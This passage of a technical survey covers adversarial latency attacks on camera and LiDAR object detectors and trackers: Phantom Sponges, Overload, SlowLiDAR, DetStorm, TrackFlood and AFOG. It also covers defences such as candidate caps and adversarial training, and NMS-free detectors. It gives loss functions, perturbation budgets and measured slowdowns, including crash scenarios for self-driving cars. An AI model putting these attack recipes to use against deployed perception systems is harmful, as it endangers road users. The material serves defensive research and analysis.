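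The disagreement probably arises from differences in the software. Chen and colleagues analysed a common GPU version of NMS that computes the IoU of every pair of boxes before it deletes any, so the number of survivors can't affect that step. The textbook algorithm works through the boxes one at a time and stops comparing a box once it has deleted it. It makes 19,999 comparisons for 20,000 identical boxes, but about 200 million for 20,000 boxes that don't overlap. An overlap term is therefore useful against the textbook algorithm but adds little against the GPU version.

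The boxes that NMS keeps also matter for later processing. Many systems track objects from frame to frame, and the tracker receives only these boxes.

### Slowing down LiDAR detectors

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *SlowLiDAR*, attack LiDAR detectors. Their loss starts with the same hinge at the confidence cutoff, and adds a term for pairs of boxes:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \max\left(\frac{\sqrt{S_i}\,\sqrt{S_j}}{D_{ij}},\; \psi\right).$$

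$S_i$ is the area of a box, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two centres, and $\psi$ is a lower limit that stops the attack from separating boxes that are already far enough apart. For two boxes of area 100 with centres 3 units apart, the ratio is 33.3. Halving their sides reduces it to 8.3, and doubling the distance instead reduces it to 16.7. The term therefore rewards avoiding overlap both by shrinking boxes and by moving them apart, whereas the area term in Phantom Sponges rewards only shrinking.

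*SlowLiDAR* describes "differentiable proxies" for parts of the pipeline that block gradients, and it would be easy to assume that NMS is one of them. It isn't. The proxies replace the step before the network that marks small blocks of space as full or empty, the same step that stopped Tu and colleagues from using gradients on some detectors. Liu and colleagues write the marking in terms of the sign function and then replace that function with

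$$\mathrm{sign}(z) \approx \tanh\bigl(k \cdot \mathrm{arctanh}(z)\bigr).$$

For $z = 0.5$, this gives 0.5 if $k = 1$ and 0.99 if $k = 5$. A larger $k$ makes the approximation more accurate but the gradients less stable. The attack thus relaxes the preprocessing and bypasses NMS by computing its loss before NMS is applied.

Liu and colleagues tested six detectors on KITTI. The attack either moved existing points or added new ones, up to 3% of the original number. On an RTX 3090 Ti, a fast desktop graphics card, moving points made the complete PIXOR detector 86 times slower and PointPillar and VoxelNet about four times slower. Ordinary attacks that change labels had almost no effect on running time.

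Much of this range is explained by how NMS was implemented. Detectors with NMS written in Python were generally more vulnerable than those with NMS in C++, a much faster language. Ratios can also mislead when the baseline is close to zero. Gu and colleagues warn of this in their survey of latency attacks and recommend reporting absolute changes in such cases.

### How much slower cameras get

The best-known figure is a tenfold slowdown, which Chen and colleagues measured on the Jetson NX. They ran 1,000 COCO images through the small YOLOv5 model, first unaltered and then attacked with Overload. The attack slowed larger graphics cards less.

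| Hardware | Normal time per image (ms) | Time under attack (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 | 230 | 10.0 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 | 62 | 5.6 |
| A10 | 14 | 52 | 3.7 |
| A100 | 16 | 54 | 3.4 |

On the Jetson, the frame rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second. Even when only a quarter of the images were adversarial, it fell to 12.3.

Shapira and colleagues tested Phantom Sponges on 15 video clips of roads. The attack raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 ms, of which NMS took 40.5 ms, and cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The attacked video took 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of about 150%, although they describe it as 251%. This test used the strongest setting, which had preserved only 18% of the objects in the Berkeley street scenes. The milder setting, which preserved 77%, lengthened the total time by 45%.

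The two attacks also differ in how much they change an image. Overload, which makes a new perturbation for each image, created 20,000 boxes with a budget of 15, while Phantom Sponges needed a budget of 70 to create 19,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 640 × 640, these budgets correspond to typical changes of about 3 and 16 brightness levels out of 255. Chen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison because the attacks have different goals. The universal pattern in Phantom Sponges has to work on images the attacker has never seen, which is a harder task.

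Xia and colleagues compare several attacks more fairly by running them all on one machine, with an RTX 3090 graphics card and the same budget of 70. They adapted Overload to produce a universal pattern, which it wasn't designed to do.

| Attack on small YOLOv5 | Candidates | Total time (ms) | NMS time (ms) | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 15.2 | 1.7 | 100% |
| Groundswell, strongest | 19,000 | 41.4 | 30.7 | 18% |
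| Groundswell, 80% target | 13,000 | 24.0 | 11.6 | 64% |
| Phantom Sponges, strongest | 18,900 | 39.8 | 26.2 | 18% |
| Overload, adapted | 15,400 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 4.5% |

Xia and colleagues describe the rise from 101 to about 19,000 candidates as more than 300-fold and the increase in time as about 250%. Gu and colleagues recalculated both from the published table and got a factor of 188 for candidates and 2.7 for time.

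The paper sets a limit of 30 ms for self-driving cars. Groundswell exceeds this limit only if the attack also hides most of the real objects, and the version that preserves 64% of them stays below it. Gu and colleagues add that no single deadline applies to all self-driving cars, since the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and system design.

Newer detectors are harder to slow down. On the small versions of YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, none of the attacks that Xia and colleagues tried raised the total time above 21 ms, compared with 13 to 15 ms normally. One reason is that YOLOv8 produces a third as many candidates as YOLOv5, so NMS has at most a ninth as many pairs to compare.

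### Attacks with a projector

The camera attacks described so far alter the digital image. Xia and colleagues suggest putting Groundswell's pattern on a sticker over the camera lens, but they tested it only digitally. Muller, Song and colleagues built DetStorm, an attack that projects patterns onto walls, signs and parked cars (*Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*).

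A projector can't change the sky, and the scene shifts as the victim's car moves. DetStorm therefore prepares a separate pattern for each of 119 kinds of surface. During the attack, a camera films the scene, a network labels the surfaces, and a program stitches the matching patterns together about 29 times per second.

The loss used to make each pattern adds three terms for pairs of boxes to the usual hinge. Two measure the distance between the boxes' centres in different ways, and the third measures the area the boxes share. The distance terms are meant to counter variants of NMS that treat boxes with nearby centres as duplicates. But the published formulas reward smaller distances, which should make such variants delete more boxes. This may be a misprint, because all of DetStorm's boxes survived in tests with two such variants, compared with 79% and 68% for Phantom Sponges.

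The team carried out 34 attacks on a real vehicle in residential and commercial areas. For safety, they measured the effect on replayed video with the vehicle stationary, which also let them repeat the measurements on other hardware. The normal times come from the Berkeley dataset rather than the same streets, so the ratios are approximate.

| Hardware | Normal delay (s) | Average under attack (s) | Longest under attack (s) |
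|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 | 7.17 | 8.1 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 6.05 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.06 | 1.79 | 3 |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The often-quoted delay of 8.1 seconds is the longest on the weakest device. The average delay on an RTX 3080 was about a fiftieth of that.

These times include tracking as well as detection. Across the experiments, tracking accounted for 42% of the delay, NMS for 41% and the network for 17%. Tracking helps to explain why the delays are much longer than in the digital tests. When Xia and colleagues ran DetStorm's pattern on an RTX 3090 without a tracker, the detector took only 41 ms per image. Because tracking takes so long, an attack can also add a lot of delay with boxes that survive NMS, which weakens the case against overlap terms for complete systems. *Can't Slow me Down* reports that the crash rate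 of a self-driving system reached 95% under one such attack, SlowTrack.

Muller and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car approaching a stalled vehicle at a junction. With a delay of at least 0.27 seconds, the camera system failed to react. In clear weather, the LiDAR sensor detected the obstacle late and the car braked dangerously hard. In rain, the LiDAR also failed to detect it and the car crashed every time. Average delays on the two fastest graphics cards were below 0.27 seconds, but the longest exceeded it.

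The attack requires surfaces that fill at least half of the camera's view and a pattern that is on average about 81% brighter than its surroundings, which makes it conspicuous. The attacker also has to know the exact detector, since patterns made for one size of YOLOv5 did not slow down another. In 63% of attempts to use a pattern on a different size, it made objects disappear instead.

### Do the delays hold up?

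*Latency NMS Attacks* (NeurIPS 2025) introduces a framework called EVADE to test whether latency attacks work outside their original experiments. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the tests covered the four attacks on NMS with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges, and Schoof and colleagues' version of Phantom Sponges. They used 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, 3 file formats for running the models and 3 image datasets. The lead author, Monteuuis, had also worked on DetStorm, which was not tested.

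The paper concludes that the attacks don't produce the delays their inventors claimed, and that the rest of the system can tolerate the delays they do produce. It also reports that the attacks don't transfer to other models, even within the same family. The two universal attacks failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed roads. The attacks still worked after a change of file format, and Overload also worked on models compressed to 8-bit numbers.

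The finding that these attacks transfer poorly between detectors is the best supported, because the papers that propose the attacks also report it. Phantom Sponges raised the number of candidates entering NMS to 19,200 on the YOLOv5 model it was made for, but to only 10 on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, fewer than for a normal image. Shapira and colleagues could attack all three models with one pattern by computing it against all of them, which requires the attacker to have a copy of each. Liu and colleagues also found little transfer between LiDAR detectors.

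How much this protects a real system depends on whether the attacker can get the right weights. Xia and colleagues argue that getting them is often easy, since many products use models that anyone can download. A company that retrains its detector on private images would be much safer.

The conclusion about delays is less certain. Gu and colleagues note that the paper's hardware finding rests on analysis rather than separate measurements of every attack on every platform. The original measurements also suggest that how much a delay matters depends on the hardware. An extra 26 ms on an RTX 3090 may be harmless if the system has time to spare, but a drop to 4.3 frames per second on a Jetson NX is hard to dismiss for a moving vehicle.

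### Caps before and after NMS

*Latency NMS Attacks* also reports that three defences worked. According to Gu and colleagues, each one removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes left after NMS. That number doesn't measure how much computation NMS did. The survey argues that only a cap on what enters a computationally heavy step, not a cap on what leaves it, limits the computation inside.

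Suppose 20,000 candidates pass the confidence cutoff and the software returns at most 300 boxes, the default in the Ultralytics code. If the program finishes NMS before cutting the list to 300, it computes up to 200 million overlaps, so the output arrives late even though its length looks normal. A sequential program that stopped as soon as it had kept 300 boxes would need at most about 6 million comparisons. The cap does protect the tracker, which never receives more than 300 boxes.

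A cap before NMS keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. It limits the number of pairs directly:

| Candidates admitted | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|
| 25,200 (every candidate in YOLOv5) | 318 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million |
| 3,000 | 4.5 million |
| 1,000 | 0.5 million |

Muller and colleagues give 30,000 as the typical cap, which is more than the number of candidates YOLOv5 produces for a 640 × 640 image, so with one label per box the cap never takes effect. In their tests, the delay fell rapidly once the cap reached 3,000. For PIXOR, Liu and colleagues found that a cap of 3,000 still left NMS 48 times slower than normal, compared with 80 times at the default setting. A cap may therefore have to be quite low to be useful.

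A low cap may discard real objects. Shapira and colleagues warn that this would help the attacker by making the detector less accurate. Muller and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit it by creating enough phantom boxes with higher scores than the real ones to replace every real detection.

But that would take a stronger attack than the ones above. The hinge stops raising a score once it reaches the cutoff, typically 0.25, so many phantom boxes should score only slightly more than that. A clearly visible car usually scores much higher and would stay among the first 1,000. Small or partly hidden objects would be at greater risk. To displace confident detections too, the attacker would have to set a higher target in the hinge, which uses more of the perturbation budget on each box.

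A time limit is another possible defense, but Chen and colleagues note that it can also help the attacker. If the software stops processing an image after a set time, it may skip the other images in the same batch and still start the next batch late.

### Changing the image or the detector

Schoof and colleagues defend against universal patterns by resizing each image vertically by a random factor before detection. The pattern depends on the exact arrangement of its pixels, so even a small stretch disrupts it. In their best result, on the large YOLOv5 model, NMS time fell from 11.2 to 1.1 ms and the share of original objects found rose from 42% to 76%. Shrinking the image worked better than enlarging it.

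The attacker in these tests didn't know about the resizing. An attacker who knew could compute the pattern over many random sizes, as Thys and colleagues did to prepare their printed patch for real cameras. Xia and colleagues used the same approach against changes in brightness. It raised the number of candidates in darker images from 6,132 to 9,555, but lowered the number under normal lighting by 7%. A resizing defence would need to be tested against patterns computed over many sizes.

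*Can't Slow me Down*, published in 2025, describes Underload, a defence that changes the detector through adversarial training. Engineers repeatedly compute attacks against the current network and train it to resist them. They face the same difficulty as attackers, because training needs gradients and running time doesn't provide any.

Underload uses the detector's objectness loss as its stand-in, a natural choice because every phantom box needs a high objectness value whatever its class or position. The training also emphasises the background, where the detector should find nothing. On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second (from about 77 to 23 ms per frame), which is faster than the 30 frames per second of an ordinary video camera. The paper describes Underload as the first specialised defence against latency attacks on detectors,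 and reports a good balance between accuracy on normal images and resistance to attack.

Adversarial training reduces the number of phantom boxes but sets no upper limit on it, so a new attack might still create thousands. It is also designed for attackers who change the image, not the network. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that flips 31 bits in the computer's memory and slows detection by up to 71.6 ms, about 20 times, without altering the image. A cap on the number of boxes entering NMS limits how much work NMS does in either case, provided the attacker can't change the cap.

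## Learned duplicate removal and detectors without NMS

Capping the number of boxes that enter NMS limits the computation but doesn't change the suppression rule. Researchers have also replaced that rule with learned behaviour, either by adding a second network that removes duplicates or by training the detector to give only one high score per object.

### A network that rescores boxes

Hosang and colleagues argue that to return one box per object, a detector needs a loss that penalises double detections. It must also process neighbouring boxes together, because a single box doesn't show whether another box has already detected the same object. In 2017 they built GossipNet, a network with both features. It runs after the detector and gives every candidate box a new score without deleting any. An ordinary confidence cutoff can then remove the duplicates.

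GossipNet treats two boxes as neighbours if their IoU is above 0.2. In the earlier example, A and C have an IoU of 0.25, so all three boxes are neighbours. For each pair of neighbours, the network takes as input the IoU, the distance between the boxes, the differences in width, height and aspect ratio, and both scores, but no image data.

The network keeps a list of 128 numbers for each box, which starts as all zeros. It updates the lists in up to 16 rounds, called blocks, each with these steps:

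1. Compress each box's list to 32 numbers.
2. For each pair of neighbours, join their two lists to 32 numbers computed from the pair's inputs.
3. Pass each pair through two layers of the network.
4. For each box, combine its pairs by taking the largest value in each position, since the number of neighbours varies.
5. Pass the result through two more layers and add it to the box's old list.

Information can therefore travel from A to C through B, much as in a chain of suppression. After the last block, three more layers turn each list into a new score.

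The training labels come from the matching used to calculate AP, applied to the new scores. A matched box gets the label $y_i = 1$ and any other box gets $y_i = -1$. With $s_i$ for the new score before it goes through a sigmoid, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i w_{y_i} \ln\left(1 + e^{-s_i y_i}\right),$$

where the weights $w$ make up for the small number of matched boxes.

Suppose the object exactly fills B and the new scores still rank A first. If a match requires an IoU of 0.75, A does not match and B gets the positive label, so training raises B's score and lowers the other two. If a match requires only 0.5, A matches the object first and B counts as a duplicate.

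### Why it has a gradient

In GossipNet, unlike in greedy NMS, detection B's new score varies continuously with detection A's score and position as long as the two remain neighbours. A loss on the new scores can therefore show how changing A would affect B.

Two discrete steps remain. A pair of detections enters or leaves the calculation when its IoU crosses 0.2, and the labels change when the matching changes. Hosang and colleagues treat the matching as fixed during backpropagation.

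They trained GossipNet separately, on the output of a finished detector, so they didn't test whether its gradient would improve the detector itself. As a replacement for greedy NMS, it gave consistent but modest gains:

| Test | Best greedy NMS (AP, %) | GossipNet (AP, %) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, people | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| COCO, heavily hidden people | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| COCO, all 80 classes | 23.5 | 24.3 |

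On PETS, a set of crowded pedestrian scenes, GossipNet gained 4.8 points over greedy NMS overall. The largest gain, 7.3 points, was for heavily occluded people, where a fixed threshold works worst. The comparison favoured greedy NMS, because its threshold was chosen using the test images.

The 16-block version took 14 ms per image on a graphics card of the time, with an average of 67 boxes per image. That is slow for a step that normally takes little time on so few boxes.

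### One correct box per object

GossipNet removes duplicates after the detector has produced them. Another option is to train the detector not to produce them. Ordinary training uses one-to-many assignment, which teaches the detector to produce duplicates by counting several boxes per object as correct. One-to-one assignment counts only one box per object as correct and treats all the others as background.

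*End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of choosing that box by measuring the mAP of FCOS, a convolutional detector, on COCO with and without NMS. The paper's complete method is known as DeFCN.

| Boxes counted as correct | With NMS (%) | Without NMS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Several per object | 40.5 | 12.1 |
| The one nearest the object's centre | 37.2 | 33.6 |
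| The one whose anchor has the highest IoU | 37.2 | 35.8 |
| The one chosen by POTO | 38.6 | 38.0 |
| POTO with a max filter | 40.0 | 39.8 |
| POTO with a max filter and an extra one-to-many loss | 41.2 | 41.1 |

Changing the labels removes most of the need for NMS, but it gives the network fewer positive examples. This probably explains why the simpler one-to-one methods score lower than the original even with NMS. The extra loss in the last row restores those examples during training and is not used at inference.

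POTO, short for "prediction-aware one-to-one", chooses the box by how well the network currently predicts the object. The quality of box $j$ as a match for object $i$ is

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbf{1}[j \in \Omega_i]\; p_j^{\,1-\alpha}\; \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_j)^{\alpha},$$

where $p_j$ is the box's score for the object's class and $\Omega_i$ is the set of predictions made near the object's centre. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.8. POTO then finds the one-to-one pairing of objects and boxes with the highest total quality.

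If the object fills B and all three boxes are in $\Omega_i$, the qualities are 0.60 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.55 for C. B becomes the only correct box. Training then lowers A's score of 0.9, which ordinary training would have raised.

### Why the score has to count

Choosing the correct box by position alone doesn't work well. With $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the score, POTO reached an mAP of only 11.8% without NMS and 29.7% with it. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in six detectors. When they added a classification term to RetinaNet's matching cost and measured position on the predicted boxes instead of the preset anchors, its AP without NMS rose from 33.6% to 37.5%, and NMS then made no difference.

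They explain this by the "score gap", the difference between the highest score and the second highest. If the matching ignores scores, it often picks a box with a middling score. Training then raises that box's score and lowers the highest one, so all the scores end up low and close together. If the matching takes scores into account, it tends to pick the box that already has the highest score, and each training step widens the gap. A cutoff can then separate that box from its neighbours.

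These results partly contradict the claim that a detector must explicitly process neighbouring boxes together. POTO alone adds no step that does this, yet its result without NMS was within 0.6 points of its result with NMS. This is probably because a convolutional network computes each score from a fairly large patch of the image that also contains the evidence for neighbouring boxes.

The max filter in the table still helped by comparing neighbours. It takes the largest value among nearby positions and adjacent scales of the network's feature maps, which makes the strongest prediction stand out. This works somewhat like NMS, but inside the network, where gradients can pass through it. When Wang, Song and colleagues applied the filter to an ordinary FCOS only after training, the mAP was 38.7%, compared with 39.8% when the network was trained with it.

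The benefit is clearest in crowded scenes. On CrowdHuman, the complete method had a recall of 96.5% without NMS. Running NMS on the human-drawn boxes gave a recall of 95.1%, so the method found more people than a perfect detector followed by NMS could have.

### Set prediction

DETR, a transformer-based detector from 2020, also uses one-to-one assignment. It predicts boxes from a fixed number of slots, called queries, rather than on a dense grid, and each query outputs one box and its class scores. Attention layers let the calculation for one query depend on the others, so DETR has both features that Hosang and colleagues asked for.

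During training, a bipartite matching algorithm pairs each real object with one query to minimize the total cost, which combines errors in class and position. If the same query is the lowest-cost match for two objects, only one of them can have it, and the other gets a different query. Unmatched queries learn to output "background".

The classification cost matters just as much for DETR. Sun and colleagues measured an AP of 40.0% with it and 12.6% without it. Adding NMS raised the AP of the model without the classification cost to 23.6% but slightly lowered the AP of the model with it.

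The original DETR took a long time to train, with 500 passes through the COCO training images compared with 36 for DeFCN. RT-DETR, a later version with 300 queries, runs fast enough for video. *YOLOv10* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small RT-DETR took 4.58 ms per image, of which the network took 4.49 ms. The small YOLOv8 took 7.07 ms, of which the network took 2.33 ms and NMS took most of the rest. These timings used the NMS settings for accuracy tests, which usually admit many weak candidates, so a deployed YOLOv8 would probably spend less time on NMS.

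### Two heads in YOLOv10 and YOLO26

YOLOv10 trains with both kinds of label. Its main network feeds two output layers, or heads, with the same structure. The first trains with several correct boxes per object and the second with only one. At inference, YOLOv10 discards the first head and uses the second without NMS.

Both heads rank the candidates for an object by the same measure,

$$m = s \cdot p^{\alpha} \cdot \mathrm{IoU}^{\beta},$$

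with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 6$. Here $p$ is the class score, and $s$ is 1 if the prediction's grid point lies inside the object and 0 otherwise. The high power on the IoU strongly favours a close fit. If the object fills B and all three grid points lie inside it, $m$ is 0.89 for B and only 0.02 for A. Using one measure means that the best box for the first head is also the best for the second, so the two heads don't train towards different winners.

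Wang, Chen and colleagues added the second head to the small YOLOv8 and dropped NMS. This cut the time per image from 7.07 to 2.44 ms and lowered the AP from 44.9% to 44.3%. Training with one-to-one labels alone gave an AP of 43.4%.

YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in 2026, also has two heads. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gradually shift the weight of the training loss from the one-to-many head to the one-to-one head, from 80:20 at the start to 10:90 at the end. In one test this raised the AP without NMS from 46.4% to 46.7%. The one-to-one head is the default and returns at most 300 boxes, but users can choose the one-to-many head with NMS instead.

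NMS still gives slightly better accuracy. In YOLOv10, the gap was 1.0 point for the smallest model and zero for the largest. Wang, Chen and colleagues concluded that small networks can't distinguish neighbouring boxes well enough. The YOLO26 results fit this explanation less well, because the gap only shrinks from 0.8 points for the smallest model to 0.6 for the largest, even though the largest YOLO26 has almost twice as many parameters as the largest YOLOv10.

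### Where gradients still stop

Removing NMS doesn't remove every discrete step:

| Step | When it happens | What the gradient leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Matching boxes to objects | Training | How a change in scores would change the labels |
| Keeping the top 300 boxes | Inference | Whether a box outside the top 300 could enter |
| Confidence cutoff | Inference | Whether a box could cross the cutoff |

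Matching affects only training. An attacker who changes an image at inference never has to differentiate it, unless the attack reuses the training loss.

Like NMS, the other two steps pass gradients only for the boxes they keep, but neither compares boxes by overlap. Greedy NMS can remove box B because it overlaps box A, but this happens after the network has finished. An NMS-free detector gives B a low score through calculations inside the network, so the gradient of B's score with respect to the pixels includes those calculations.

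The heads of recent YOLO detectors contain another obstacle, a stop-gradient, which lets values pass forward but blocks derivatives on the way back. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of the YOLO family, describes one on YOLOv10's one-to-one branch. During training, it keeps the one-to-one loss from changing the shared part of the network. It also cuts the gradient path from the one-to-one scores to the image, but an attacker can restore that path without changing the detector's output.

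### TrackFlood

An NMS-free detector does the same amount of work whatever the image contains, so latency attacks on NMS cannot slow it down. In *TrackFlood*, published in September 2026, Gu and colleagues instead attack the next stage, the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame. The tracker predicts where each known object should be and matches these predictions to the new detections. For $T$ tracked objects and $D$ detections, it fills a table with $T \times D$ entries. Phantom boxes increase $D$ immediately and $T$ in later frames, because the tracker keeps a lost object in memory for 30 frames.

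The attack needs scores that gradients can flow through. For YOLOv10 and YOLO26, the program reruns the one-to-one head without the stop-gradient and reads all 8,400 scores before the top-k step. For RT-DETR, it reads the 300 queries' class scores from the last layer.

To count the boxes above the cutoff $\tau$, the attack replaces the yes-or-no test on each score $c_i$ with a steep sigmoid:

$$w_i = \sigma\bigl(\alpha(c_i - \tau)\bigr)\, m_i, \qquad L_{\text{flood}} = \sum_i w_i.$$

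The mask $m_i$ excludes the grey borders that the software adds around the camera image. With $\tau = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 50$, the stand-in gives these values:

| Score | Exact count | Smooth count | Slope of the smooth count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| 0.24 | 0 | 0.38 | 12 |
| 0.26 | 1 | 0.62 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

The four values add up to 2.0, which matches the exact count. Raising the scores to 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.92 brings the smooth count to 3.9. But the slopes show that the gradient comes almost entirely from boxes close to the cutoff, so a box at 0.05 has almost no influence on the direction of the next step.

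This may be why the count worked poorly on RT-DETR, whose unmatched queries have learned to output "background". For that detector, Gu and colleagues use a hinge instead:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, (\tau + \gamma) - c_i\bigr)\, m_i.$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, the loss pushes every score below 0.55 upwards with a slope of 1, however low the score is. This target is well above the cutoff, so the phantom boxes' scores don't stop rising at 0.25, as they do with the hinge in Phantom Sponges.

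Both versions also include a "spread" term that rewards a high variance of the box centres, weighted by $w_i$. Gu and colleagues argue that boxes at horizontal positions 10, 40, 60 and 90 (variance 850) become four tracks, whereas boxes at 48, 50, 51 and 52 (variance about 2) may merge into one.

However, the attack measures positions on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies the spread by 0.1, so the spread term can't exceed 0.05. Raising a single score from 0.24 to 0.26 adds almost five times that much to the count. The spread term therefore probably has little effect, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the attack without it.

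### How much slower the system gets

The main tests ran on a Jetson AGX Orin computer, using driving scenes from KITTI. For each detector, the researchers computed one fixed pattern and added it to 593 images they hadn't used to make it. The budget is the most the pattern can change each pixel, out of 255 brightness levels. The table shows how many times longer the detector and tracker together took with the pattern added, for two trackers.

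| Detector | ByteTrack, 8/255 | ByteTrack, 32/255 | OC-SORT, 8/255 | OC-SORT, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, smallest | 1.47 | 6.90 | 2.11 | 13.54 |
| YOLO26, smallest | 1.18 | 3.10 | 1.37 | 5.09 |
| RT-DETR, large | 1.09 | 1.90 | 1.11 | 2.19 |

The detector's own time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times normal throughout, so the tracker caused all of the slowdown.

At the smaller budget, the effect was modest, and every frame finished within 33 ms, the limit for 30 frames per second, with either tracker. The 13.54-fold slowdown required a budget four times as large, which would make the pattern much easier to see. In that test, YOLOv10 output an average of 238 boxes per frame, and every frame exceeded the 33 ms limit.

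RT-DETR seems the most resistant in the table, partly because its network takes longer, so any added delay is a smaller share of the total. On the same images it normally reports about 23 boxes, compared with 6 for the YOLO models. In another run at 8/255, the attack raised RT-DETR's count from 22.8 to 65.4 and made ByteTrack itself 2.22 times slower, the largest slowdown among the three detectors in that run, but total time rose by only 22%.

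The patterns also vary in strength. Across four sets of measurements with RT-DETR, ByteTrack and the same budget, the total time rose by 5% to 22%. The differences in the 8/255 columns are therefore too small to rank the detectors.

A large fixed processing time per frame can mask how much an attack slows a tracker. BoT-SORT's optional correction for camera movement takes 12 to 21 ms per frame, regardless of the detector's output. A large number of phantom boxes made the tracker 1.23 times slower with this correction on and 3.08 times slower with it off.

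### Limiting what the tracker receives

As a defence, Gu and colleagues limited the number of boxes passed from the detector to the tracker, keeping only the $K$ highest-scoring boxes in each frame or only a few from each region of the image. They tested this with ByteTrack against attacks at 8/255.

| Detector | Boxes admitted | Normal detections kept | Total time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
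| RT-DETR | No cap | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26 | No cap | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 88% | 1.09 |

For RT-DETR, the strict cap seems worse than the attack, because it discards 58% of the ordinary detections to avoid a delay of 8%. The cap would look better against a stronger flood, but it was not tested at larger budgets. A loose cap isn't much use either, because YOLO26's built-in limit of 300 boxes is higher than the 238 in the strongest flood.

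The tracker's workload can also grow across frames despite the cap. If the cap admits 10 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps each for 30 frames, an attacker can still build up roughly 300 tracks. Phantom boxes that outscore the real ones could replace them, as with a cap before NMS, and the tracker would then run on time but follow the wrong objects.

The paper lists further limits. The attacker needs the model's weights and must alter the digital image between the camera and the detector. Many of the phantom boxes had labels such as "chair" or "umbrella", which driving software could filter out before tracking. In the tests, the detector and tracker ran one after the other. If they run in parallel, a slower tracker delays the whole system only when it takes longer than the detector.

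### AFOG

Making a detector respond late is only one kind of attack. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, a paper from the ICCV 2025 conference, attack the accuracy of transformer detectors. Their method, AFOG, is a form of PGD that also learns where in the image to concentrate the changes:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x + A \odot P\right).$$

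$P$ is the perturbation, and $A$ is a map with a weight for each pixel. Every weight starts at 1, and each step updates both $A$ and $P$ using gradients. Although $A$ is called an "attention map", it is part of the attack, not the transformer.

The basic version treats the detector's output on the clean image as correct, then changes the image to increase the errors in class and position. A vanishing version sets the target to "no objects". A fabrication version keeps even the detector's low-confidence predictions and treats them all as certain. None of these losses needs a gradient through NMS.

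With a budget of about 8/255 and ten steps, AFOG sharply reduced the mAP of all twelve detectors tested on COCO. These are four of them:

| Detector | No attack (%) | Basic (%) | Vanishing (%) | Fabrication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The vanishing version left no detector with an mAP above 5.1%. This includes EVA, which has over a billion parameters, about 26 times as many as the DETR in the table, so size gave little protection. Unusually for a transformer, DETA uses NMS. The basic attack worked least well on DETA, but the other two versions worked about as well on it as on the other detectors, so this isn't good evidence that NMS protects a detector.

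Learning the map improved the attack by an average of 15.1%. Yahn and colleagues also report that AFOG beats earlier attacks by a wide margin. For example, it left a detector built on the Swin transformer with 7.3%, compared with 42.3% under an earlier attack. That comparison is uneven because the earlier attack computed its changes on a different model, while AFOG had full access to the one it attacked.

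### Is a detector without NMS easier to attack?

Removing NMS protects the detector from latency attacks on NMS and takes away the timing signal that Biton and colleagues used to hide objects. The tracker remains exposed, and TrackFlood exploits this weakness. Removing NMS did not create the weakness, since DetStorm had already slowed trackers behind detectors with NMS.

The protection can also disappear during deployment. Jocher and colleagues explain that some devices don't support the top-k operation, so the software automatically exports YOLO26 with its other head, which needs NMS. Attacks on NMS may then work again on a model marketed as NMS-free.

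Without NMS, phantom boxes can overlap and still be returned, as long as their scores are high enough and they fit within the limit on the number of boxes. If an attack gave the three example boxes scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, an NMS-free detector would return all of them. Those scores may be harder to produce, though, because the network has learned to give low scores to the neighbours of a high-scoring box. An attack on RT-DETR can also use only 300 boxes, compared with 8,400 in the YOLO models.

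Hiding an object may become slightly easier, because one-to-one training leaves fewer high-scoring boxes per object. If the boxes on an object score 0.9, 0.05 and 0.03, the attacker has to suppress only the first. However, changing the image to weaken the first box may also weaken whatever kept the second box's score low, so the second box could replace it. White-box attacks with a pre-NMS loss already hide objects well, so there is little room for improvement.

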